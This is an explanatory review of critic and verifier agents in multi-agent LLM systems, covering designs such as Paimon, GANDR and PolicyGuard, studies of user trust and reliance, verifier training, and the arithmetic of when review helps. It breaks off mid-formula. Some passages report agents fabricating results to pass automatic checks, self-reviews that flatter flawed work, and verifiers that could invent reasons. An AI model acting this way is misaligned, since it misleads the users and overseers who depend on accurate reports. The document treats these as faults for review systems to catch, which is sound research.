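# Critic and Verifier Agents in Multi-Agent LLM Systems: How They Are Built, and Whether Users Should See Their Critiques

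## What critic and verifier agents do, and how trust in a reviewed answer is measured

A critic agent is an AI program that reads another AI program's work and writes down what is wrong with it. A verifier agent decides whether the work passes. Developers add them to systems that write reports, fix software or run scientific simulations, because a language model can produce a fluent but wrong answer with no sign of the mistake in the text.

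An agent here is a language model running in a loop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes how the model receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine, reads the results, and continues until it judges the task finished. A multi-agent system splits a task among several such loops, each with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text the model receives as input for its next step. The producer is the agent whose answer, code or action the critic reviews. The producer and critic may run on the same model in separate contexts, or on models from two different companies.

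### One request, from draft to delivery

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading open-source AI research tools work. A searcher agent condenses the web pages that a search engine returns, a researcher agent turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Factual and citation errors can enter as text passes from one agent to the next. In one such system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of those errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes.

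The councillor's draft contains a common kind of error. It says that a certain heat pump keeps working at −20 °C and cites a real page about heat pumps, but the page never mentions that temperature.

The producer hands the draft to a critic. The critic opens the cited page, finds nothing about −20 °C, and writes a critique saying that the source does not support the sentence, so the producer should find a better source or drop the claim. A verifier gives a verdict, which may be a single word (pass or fail) or a score. One agent can supply both the critique and the verdict. The producer revises the draft and the critic reads the new version. This review loop ends when the draft passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds. The councillor then gets the report, which may or may not show any sign of the critique, depending on the product.

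*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a system for simulating materials atom by atom that separates the verdict from the critique. Two GPT-5 critics read the full record of a subtask, and each votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. A Concern marks a possible problem rather than a definite error, such as an agent reporting results without opening the output files. The system combines the votes into a verdict. If the verdict is Revise, another model summarises the objections for the agent that did the work. If the critics are still unsatisfied when the retries run out, the system marks the subtask as a failure.

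Reviewers make mistakes too. A false alarm is an objection to correct work, such as when the critic overlooks a table on the cited page that gives the figure for −20 °C. A miss is a real error that the reviewer lets through.

### Self-checks, votes and test programs

The simplest alternative to a critic is to ask the producer to check its own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that agents grading their own work tend to praise it even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, finding real bugs but then giving reasons to approve the work anyway. However, Anthropic's engineers found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a producer critical of itself.

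Experiments partly support this. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models left mistakes in their own output that they would have corrected in someone else's text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) took wrong claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 and changed only the label showing where each claim came from. Models openly rejected a claim much more often when it was labelled as coming from an outside source instead of their own earlier thought. Under the best label, the rejection rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve tests. Relabelling made the errors easier for others to see, but final answers did not improve to the same extent because the models had often already worked out the right result silently.

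A reviewer that starts in a fresh session can still miss most errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. On a score that combines errors found with the share of findings that were real, a review in a fresh session reached 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to separate the two. The fresh session missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors.

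In majority voting, the system generates several answers and returns the most common one, so no agent reads or critiques another's work. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting alone raised a small model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%, and that it accounted for most of the gain usually credited to agents debating each other. A fair test of a critic therefore has to compare it with spending the same money on extra answers. Voting suits short answers, but a twelve-page report has no most common version to return.

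A critic is also similar to a program that runs tests. Afoud and Wu call such a program a gate, and contrast it with a judge, which is a language model answering a question that no program can. A gate might be a compiler or a pattern match. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it misses any fault that its author didn't write a rule for. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents, which are now old, had probably never existed. When they gave three models a link-checking program, dead links fell below 1%. That program would miss the councillor's bad citation because the page exists. A checker would have to read both the page and the sentence citing it to discover that the page doesn't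 support the sentence.

### A better answer and a better decision

Review may improve the answer, and showing the review may improve the user's decision. These two effects are easy to confuse, and most published numbers measure only the quality of the answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave seven coding models a separate critic that started in a fresh context and could run its own checks but could not edit the work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the critic raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on how it worked. Prompting the coding models to check their own work at the end raised it by 0.7 to 6.0 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the best self-check gained nearly as much as the best critic (6.2 points versus 6.6), and the critic's main advantage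 was its lower cost. The critic was also a different model from all seven coding models, so some of the gain may come from using a second model rather than from making the critic separate.

Companies report the same kind of result for commercial products. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a Microsoft research tool in which one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it before the user sees it. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes and Claude reviews. Factual accuracy was 2.58 points higher than with the single-model version on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. The benchmark scored the reports, not whether people who read them made better decisions.

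An experiment on used-car prices shows that people can trust advice more even when it is no more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people price advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. People followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, but seeing them disagree made little difference to their decisions. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so people treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right when it wasn't one. Neither assessment reviewed the other, so the experiment doesn't directly test how people respond to a critic's verdict. But the councillor could easily make the same mistake on reading "checked by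 a second AI", and stop looking for an error that both agents had missed.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice distinguish trust from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as concerning whether people act on that party's advice. Trust is a state of mind that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire or a rating. They measure reliance, which is behaviour, by watching whether a person adopts the system's answer.

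Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. For example, a councillor with a meeting in ten minutes may distrust the report and still read from it.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which requires the person to tell the two cases apart. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will do well on average without showing that they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

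### Answer, advice, answer again

The standard experiment comes from older research on how people take advice from other people. A "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI and found that 20 used a version of this experiment.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran a typical experiment. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and chose again. They then saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

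The first answer matters because it shows what the person would have done without help. If the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer says little about the AI's influence. The informative cases are the disagreements:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
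| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Srinivasan and Thomason compute over-reliance as how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it and it is wrong. Under-reliance is how often they do not switch when they disagree with it and it is right. The switch rate is how often they switch across all disagreements. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

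About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use only the advice and the final answer, not the person's initial answer. They count a person as over-relying even when the AI only confirmed an answer that was already wrong and the advice changed nothing. Their rates of over-reliance are therefore not comparable with those from studies that also use the initial answer.

The standard experiment also differs from ordinary use because it requires people to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the councillor can simply open the report. Researchers use this requirement as a remedy for over-reliance, so the experiment probably understates how much people over-rely on AI. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, came closer to the councillor's position by asking 208 people to either use the AI's prediction or do more research for each fact-check.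 A long report can also be partly right and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a user may keep one claim and discard the next, which a single switch-or-stay measure cannot record.

### When a fall in trust helps

Showing people a critic's objections may well lower their trust. Whether that helps depends on whether they lose trust in the AI's wrong answers or its correct ones. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

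Rejecting every answer a critic objects to improves a user's decisions, compared with accepting everything, only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, a user who accepts them all makes 80 sound decisions. Suppose the user instead sees a critic's objections to 30 answers and rejects those 30. If 18 of the rejected answers are wrong and 12 are right, sound decisions rise to 86 (68 right answers accepted and 18 wrong ones rejected). If the split is 15 and 15, the total stays at 80. If the critic objects at random, about 6 of the rejected answers are wrong and 24 are right, and the total drops to 62. Acceptance falls from 100 to 70 in all three cases, and a trust survey might well show the same drop in trust in each.

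A user who obeys every objection benefits only if the critic catches more errors than it raises false alarms. If 80% of answers are correct, the critic must flag wrong answers at more than four times the rate it flags right ones. If 95% are correct, the ratio must exceed nineteen, so a more accurate producer makes it harder for the critic to help. This assumes that accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer could injure someone, many more false alarms are acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the user obeys objections without checking them. A user who responds to an objection by opening the cited page can do better than these ratios suggest.

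### Kinds of evidence

Theory can be used to work out when a second checker should help, given how often it errs and whether it errs on the same cases as the agent that produced the answer. Benchmark experiments measure whether adding a critic improves a system's answers, but they involve no users. Transcripts and error analyses show how reviews go wrong, and product documentation shows what companies let users see. Experiments with human checkers test whether an AI's critique helps a person find errors, and experiments with ordinary users test whether showing them an objection improves their decisions. Surveys record how much trust people report, which may not match how they act.

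Few studies show users a critic agent's verdict inside a working multi-agent system. Most evidence on trust comes from substitutes such as second opinions, panels of AI advisors and staged debates, some of which resemble a critic's verdict much more closely than others.

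## How a review step is built

The designer of a review step has to decide when the critic runs, what information it gets and how much power it has. Working systems differ on nearly all of these choices.

| Choice | Usual options |
|---|---|
| When the review happens | Before an action, after a step, or at completion |
| What the critic sees | The result alone, or also the producer's reasoning and the record of its work |
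| What the critic can do | Read, search, or run programs and tests |
| What the critic returns | A score, a verdict, a written critique or a proposed fix |
| How several critics combine | Voting, averaging, or a further agent that settles disputes |
| What power the critic has | It blocks the work, or only comments on it |
| When the loop stops | On approval, at a limit on rounds, or when revisions go in circles |

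### When the review happens

When to review an agent's work depends largely on whether anyone can undo a mistake. If an airline's AI agent cancels the wrong booking, a review at the end of the conversation comes too late. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a verifier between a customer-service agent and the airline's booking system. The verifier reviews every call that would change something, such as booking or cancelling a flight. It doesn't review calls that only look something up, so those add no extra processing.

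A review after each step can catch an error before the producer builds on it. *DeepPresenter* (2026) describes a slide-making agent trained on examples from runs with a critic that reviews each step. After the agent inspects a slide, the critic points out a defect, such as low contrast, and suggests a fix, such as a different text colour. The agent makes the change before continuing. Agents seldom check their own work this often. In the coding experiments by Zhang and colleagues, only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns led to a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

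Reviewing a draft when it is complete takes only one pass, and the critic judges the work in the form the user will receive. But by then an early mistake may have affected all the work that followed.

### What the critic sees

A critic that reads the producer's reasoning knows what the producer was trying to do, but the reasoning may also lead it to approve bad work. Bousselham, Caron and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LOCI* with questions about small details in large photographs. A Locator agent writes code to extract up to four crops from the photograph, and a Critic decides whether they are enough to answer the question. When asked where a red car was relative to a police car, the Locator found the police car in the first round, failed in the second and found the red car in the third.

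LOCI's Critic receives the question, the whole photograph and the crops, but never the Locator's written explanation. Both agents are the same model with different prompts. On a set of 191 questions, this design answered 92.7% correctly. When the researchers also showed the Critic the Locator's explanation, accuracy fell to 87.2%, below the 89.2% that the Locator reached without a critic. The gap between the two versions of the Critic is only about ten questions, so its exact size is uncertain. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the gap to the Critic being persuaded by wrong explanations after a few rounds.

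Paimon, the atomistic-simulation system from the previous section, instead gives its critics the full record of the agent's work. According to *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, one of the critics' jobs is to notice when an agent detects that its task has failed and makes up results to pass the automatic checks. A critic that saw only the results file would have little chance of noticing this.

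Hiding too much can also make a critic useless. Kang and colleagues hid the conversation between customer and agent from their verifier, which then approved no changes in the 104 simulated runs where the customer was entitled to one. The airline's policy requires, for example, that customers confirm a booking after seeing a full summary, and only the conversation shows whether they did. The agent's success rate on requests it should refuse rose from 95.8% to 99.0%, as one would expect when the verifier approves so little.

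These results are compatible if one separates evidence from argument. A customer's "yes" is evidence the verifier needs, while the Locator's explanation is an argument for the Locator's own work. A full record of an agent's run contains both, which may be why such records have mixed effects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, critics that saw the full record did better on command-line tasks, but worse on visual tasks, than critics that saw only the changes. Neither kind was consistently better on software bugs.

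For the councillor's heat-pump report, this suggests giving the critic the draft and the cited pages, but not the producer's notes on why it chose them. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for legal questions whose critic sees the question, the retrieved legal passages and the final draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. The critic and the drafter run on the same model, so hiding the reasoning doesn't remove any bias the model has toward its own kind of answer.

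A verifier can also check the work twice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes one that scores each criterion first from the text of the agent's actions and then again with screenshots. In an earlier version, the model that wrote the criteria sometimes based them on what the agent had done instead of what the task required, and the agent passed as a result.

### What the critic can do

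The simplest critics only read text. PolicyGuard's verifier, for example, makes a single pass over the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for the action it is checking. This is enough when the text already contains everything the verifier needs.

GANDR's critic also has tools. One is a pattern-matching program that checks whether the answer has the required structure. Another splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the passage it cites. A check like this would catch the councillor's −20 °C claim.

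Critic agents that review software can run the program, as they did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Those critics were not allowed to edit the program, which kept their own repairs from reaching the user unreviewed.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the work further. One agent proposes checks, another runs them, and a third audits the resulting evidence. This guards against tests that run without errors but have little to do with the claim. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives its verifier a library of "skills", each describing a common kind of failure and how to check for it. The skills don't include answers to particular tasks, so the verifier still has to do the checking.

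### What the critic returns

A score is easy to compare and average, but the producer can't tell from it what to change. *Reasoning with Autoregressive-Diffusion Collaborative Thoughts* (2026) describes a critic that scores generated images from 0 to 1 and adds a written objection if the score is too low. One objection is that a red cube is floating when it should rest on a table.

PolicyGuard's verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the action. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the missing step or the next question for the customer in one to three sentences. For example, if the agent tries to book a flight without offering insurance, the verifier tells it to offer insurance. The agent can act on that immediately, whereas it might repeat the same call if told only that the action was blocked.

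GANDR's critic labels every claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. In one example, the draft cited clause 9 of a contract for the claim that the contract did not address ownership of intellectual property. The critic marked the claim unsupported because clause 9 is about sharing revenue. Qian and colleagues compared the critic's labels on 148 claims with the judgements of two people with legal training. About 80% of the claims that the critic flagged lacked full support, and it caught 88% of all such claims. But the critic and the annotators agreed only weakly on which of the four labels to use, so an interface that showed users all four would make the critic look more precise than it is.

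The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* returns a "certificate" that sets out the claims, the checks and the sources of the evidence. It can also decline to give a verdict, so it doesn't have to guess yes or no on claims it has no way to test.

### How several critics combine

Averaging is the simplest way to combine reviews. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes an agent that acts in a physical or simulated environment and proposes several possible next actions. A verifier judges each action several times, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0, and the agent carries out the action with the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the verifier's judgements, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

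Agreement between attempts can hide mistakes. *VeriHarness* compares several attempts at the same task. A "disagreement resolver" gathers evidence on points where the attempts differ, and a "consensus challenger" tests points on which they agree, which a simple majority vote would treat as settled. In a fresh context, the system then uses the evidence from both checks to choose an attempt and plan how to revise it.

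### Blocking or advising

When PolicyGuard's verifier blocks an action, the call never reaches the booking system. Similarly, the verifier in *Trust but Verify* (2026) decides whether the system reports an answer or abstains, after questioning the producer about the weak parts of its argument.

In GANDR, a pattern-matching program decides whether a draft is acceptable, and the critic only advises. The first draft passes the program's check in 98.6% of runs. GANDR returns the critic's labels with the answer, including any that mark a claim as unsupported.

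Qian and colleagues originally gave the critic the power to block answers. An answer had to score 0.95 on the critic's check of its claims, a stricter threshold than the critic could judge reliably. The system rewrote almost every answer, and the answers got worse with each round. With the blocking critic, 48.1% of answers reached the right conclusion with only valid citations, compared with 70.8% when the critic only advised. A false alarm does little harm as a comment but can do real damage when it forces a rewrite. However, an advisory critic leaves the reader to deal with its objections.

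### When the loop stops

In *Reasoning with Autoregressive-Diffusion Collaborative Thoughts*, the loop ends when the score passes a threshold, when the round limit is reached, or when the instructions keep alternating between the same versions. Without the last condition, a system could use up all its rounds switching between two versions.

The limit on rounds ranges from three in GANDR to ten in LOCI, but what a system does at the limit matters more to the user. LOCI answers the question with whatever crops it has, even though its Critic never accepted them. GANDR returns its result marked as not passed, with the full record of the critic's objections. Paimon marks the piece of work as failed.

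The pseudocode below puts the choices together. It assumes a retry limit and three possible verdicts.

```
draft = producer(task)

for round = 1 to MAX_ROUNDS:
    reviews = [critic(task, draft, evidence) for each critic]
    verdict = combine(reviews)        # PASS, REVISE or FAIL

    if verdict is PASS:
        return draft, "passed", reviews
    if verdict is FAIL or round = MAX_ROUNDS or draft repeats an old one:
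        leave the loop

    draft = producer(task, draft, reviews)

# The critics still object
if a wrong answer could do serious harm:
    return no answer, "withheld", reviews
else:
    return draft, "disputed", reviews
```

The loop checks the round limit before it asks for another revision. If it checked afterwards, the user could receive a final draft that no critic had read. The last four lines handle unresolved disagreement. If the critic still objected to the −20 °C claim after the last round, the councillor would get the report marked "disputed", with the objection attached.

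### The critic committee in the simulation system

In Paimon, each producer agent operates one scientific program. The committee reviews molecular simulation scripts before the agent submits them, because a full run of one such workflow takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor. It reviews the other agents' work once it is finished.

A critic can cast one of four votes. Malicious is for an agent that fabricates results after recognising its own failure. A single Malicious vote produces a Fail verdict, and a single Reject produces Revise. The threshold for Concerns is 0.5, so they lead to Revise only if more than half of the critics raise them. With two critics, the rules produce the following verdicts.

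| Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Malicious and any other vote | Fail |
| Reject and any vote except Malicious | Revise |
| Concern and Concern | Revise |
| Concern and Pass | Pass |
| Pass and Pass | Pass |

In the row with one Concern, the work goes ahead because one critic out of two is exactly half, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The system sends feedback only with a Revise verdict, so the agent never receives the concern. This rule keeps weak objections from holding up good work, but it also discards a disagreement that a user might have wanted to know about.

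*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* describes a critic finding an error in a thermal-conductivity task. The agent's script left out the "virial" option, which the heat calculation needs. The simulation would have run normally and produced plausible but wrong numbers. The critic compared the script with the program's documentation and returned a Revise verdict that named the missing option. The agent added it, and the new script passed.

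The committee has two turns. If the subtask fails after both are used, the system by default clears the agent's memory and retries the subtask once. If the retry also fails because of the critics, the orchestrator, which plans the whole job, receives a summary of their last objections and can return to an earlier stage or drop the subtask.

LOCI's single critic chooses between "ongoing" and "final" and has no separate label for doubts. This suits its task, where a wrong objection only leads to another round of cropping. Separating doubts from definite errors matters more in Paimon, because a needless revision delays the work and a missed error can waste hours of computing.

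### Training a verifier to report real flaws

All the LOCI and Paimon critics are ordinary models with special instructions. Developers can also train a critic by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends on what the score measures.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list the problems it found and then give its own score. Its reward was

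1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

provided that it followed the required format. A matching score earned 1, and a score one level off earned 0.5.

This reward does not depend on the list of problems. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a step in the middle. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but flags a correct line at the start as an error still earns the full reward. Training would therefore not penalize a verifier for guessing the score and inventing the reasons. A producer that tried to fix the invented flaw would rework a line that was already correct, and a user who read the critique would be misled even though the score was right.

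Shao and colleagues added a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians scored a set of the first verifier's reviews, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those scores. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the proof's score. The new reward is a product:

format × accuracy of the score × quality of the review

Because the terms multiply, a review that gets 0 from the meta-verifier earns no reward even if it scores the proof correctly. The average quality of the reviews, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from the meta-verifier, so mathematicians might have seen a smaller improvement in the reviews.

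The model that wrote the proofs had a bad habit of its own. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-score × quality of its self-review)

Under this formula, a model that writes a fatally flawed proof and gives itself full marks earns 0. If it admits the failure and describes the flaws correctly, it earns 0.24. A rigorous proof with an accurate self-review earns 1, so the model gains something by admitting a mistake but much more by solving the problem.

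The researchers also replaced human labels with repeated reviews in the last two rounds of training. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a score of 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

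For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 reviews or it had completed 16 rounds. A flaw that the model detects even occasionally is unlikely to survive that many reviews. But because the model was reviewing its own proofs, any flaw it never detects would pass every time.

### Training the producer and verifier together

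*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the expense of expert scores by training a solver and a verifier together on maths problems with known answers. In each of at most two rounds, the solver proposes a solution and the verifier ends its review with "approve" or "reject". Both agents then get the same reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a small penalty for invalid output.

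The shared reward measures the team's success, so it is a poor guide to whether the verifier was right. A verifier loses no reward for rejecting a correct solution if the solver gives the same answer again, and it earns none for rejecting a wrong solution if the solver's next attempt is also wrong. The reward could therefore fail to correct a verifier that habitually raises harmless false alarms.

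Feng and colleagues focused on a different problem, caused by how the usual training method assigns credit. The system attempts the same question several times. The method then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every step that every agent took in that attempt. This works badly when some agents act more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

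Suppose a hypothetical system with a search agent succeeds in four attempts out of five. The agent searches once in each successful attempt and four times in the failed one, which runs out of turns. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each search in a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5, and each search in the failed attempt gets (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2. The average over all eight searches is −0.75. Training would discourage whatever the search agent did, mainly because the failed attempt contained more searches.

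Dr. MAS calculates the average and standard deviation separately for each agent, using only the steps in which that agent acted. In the example, both become 0.5 for the search agent. The successful searches get +1 and the others get −1, so the average is zero.

The researchers saw a severe version of this problem in a real system, where a verifier decided whether there was enough evidence to answer a question and then called either a search agent or an answer agent. When the three agents were separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the usual method taught the system to stop searching. It averaged 28.0% on seven sets of questions, compared with 43.8% under Dr. MAS. Feng and colleagues blame the very large training updates that the mismatch can cause. The system did not stop searching when all three agents shared one model, so the danger depends on how the developer sets up the agents.

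### Training agents on written critiques

Developers can also use critiques to train the producer, so that it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had small "student" models attempt customer-service and online-shopping tasks. A larger expert model then reviewed each attempt turn by turn. Wherever the student had gone wrong, the expert wrote a critique and the action the student should have taken.

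The researchers then trained the student to produce the expert's critique and correction after seeing its own mistake. The student learned by imitation, with no numerical reward for success. Training also included the student's correct turns, at a tenth of the weight. The finished agent works without a critic.

An alternative to training on critiques is to train the student on the expert's own attempts. In the simulated shop, three small models trained this way learned to keep searching for products until they ran out of turns. Their completion rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% before training to between 15.0% and 19.1% after. Imitating the expert worked on the airline and retail tasks, where it beat training on critiques for two of the three models.

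Students that learned only from critiques did better than students that saw only corrected actions with no explanation, in all eight comparisons and by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Learning why an action was wrong seems to carry over to new tasks better than learning the correct action for one case.

The expert could see reference solutions and the marking criteria, which a critic in real use would not have. When Zeng and colleagues took these away, the students' success rate fell by an average of 7.5 points. Detailed instructions on how to critique made less difference.

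### Learning when to call a critic

Reviewing every step takes a lot of computing, and many steps don't need it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a verifier for coding agents that scores the agent's proposed action. The system uses the score to decide whether to carry out the action or generate alternatives and compare them, so it uses the most computing on steps where a comparison is likely to help.

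*LocalAgent* (2026) trains an image-comparison model to decide for itself when to use its verification tool. Most of the reward is for a correct answer. The model also gets a smaller reward for using the tool on cases it can't solve without it, and for not using it on cases it can. Simply adding these rewards would let the model earn points for good tool use while still giving wrong answers, so *LocalAgent* caps the smaller reward when the answer is wrong.

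Unnecessary criticism can also spoil good work. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this by replaying 1,864 agent runs and trying four kinds of help at every step except the last, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. One kind was a critic that tested the work in a copy of the environment. If it found a problem, it sent a critique with a corrected next action; otherwise it sent nothing.

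For all four kinds of help, intervening at a random step lowered the average score on runs that would have succeeded anyway. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, the average fell by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Questioning a sound plan can evidently lead a producer to abandon it.

Li and colleagues estimated an agent's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. This estimate helped identify runs that were likely to fail, but it was a poor guide to where intervening would help, because some failing runs cannot be saved and the least certain step is often not the one where advice helps most. They therefore trained a monitor to predict how much an intervention at each step would change the final score. The monitor intervenes only if the predicted gain is above a threshold, which they set to limit the share of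 successful runs it disturbs. It did better than versions trained to predict failure, and a strict limit worked better than intervening more often.

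## When a second checker helps in theory

When a producer is usually right, its critic has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error. Suppose a producer gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its critic flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Passed | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

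Of the 22 flags, 14 (64%) are justified. Of the 78 answers that pass, 6 (7.7%) are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers before the review.

Now suppose a new producer is right 95% of the time and the critic stays the same. Out of 100 answers, the critic flags an average of 3.5 of the 5 wrong ones and 9.5 of the 95 right ones, so only about 27% of its flags are justified. The critic would seem much less reliable to a user, although only the producer has changed.

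In practice, the critic may also catch a smaller share of errors when the producer is better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using a basic set of tests as the verifier. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o.

### Errors repaired and answers spoiled

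A flag improves nothing until someone acts on it. If the producer revises the flagged answers, it has to repair more errors than it spoils right answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes this condition as

c > γ × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that were right before revision, c is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and γ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The multiplier p / (1 − p) is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%, the same as for a user who acts on every objection.

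A review loop that helps a weaker producer can harm a stronger one. Suppose the checker flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the producer revises every flagged answer, repairing half of the wrong ones and spoiling a quarter of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, a producer with 80% accuracy repairs 7 and spoils 2 on average, so its accuracy rises to 85%. A producer with 95% accuracy repairs 1.75 and spoils about 2.4, so its accuracy falls to 94.4%.

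Reitich shows how large both effects can be. Two small models each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled 10 correct ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. A worked solution is not a critique, but a critique's net effect can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the answers spoiled from the answers corrected.

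Newer models also change some correct answers to wrong ones when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models to judge whether errors in a simulator undermined a recommendation, and then to review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

An accurate verdict is useful partly because it shows the producer which answers to leave alone. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models whether their first answers were right, without revealing the correct answers. The models varied widely in how often they could fix a wrong answer, but all five kept between 97% and 99.9% of the answers they had been told were right. Much of the improvement over ordinary self-review came from keeping those answers.

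### Retrying until the critic approves

A system can discard a rejected answer and try again instead of revising it. We assume for now that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of being right. Each attempt then has a 72% chance of being right and passing, a 6% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 22% chance of being rejected.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
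|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% |

In every row, 7.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that the user gets an answer, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right. Iyengar gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, the chance of delivering a right answer within N attempts is

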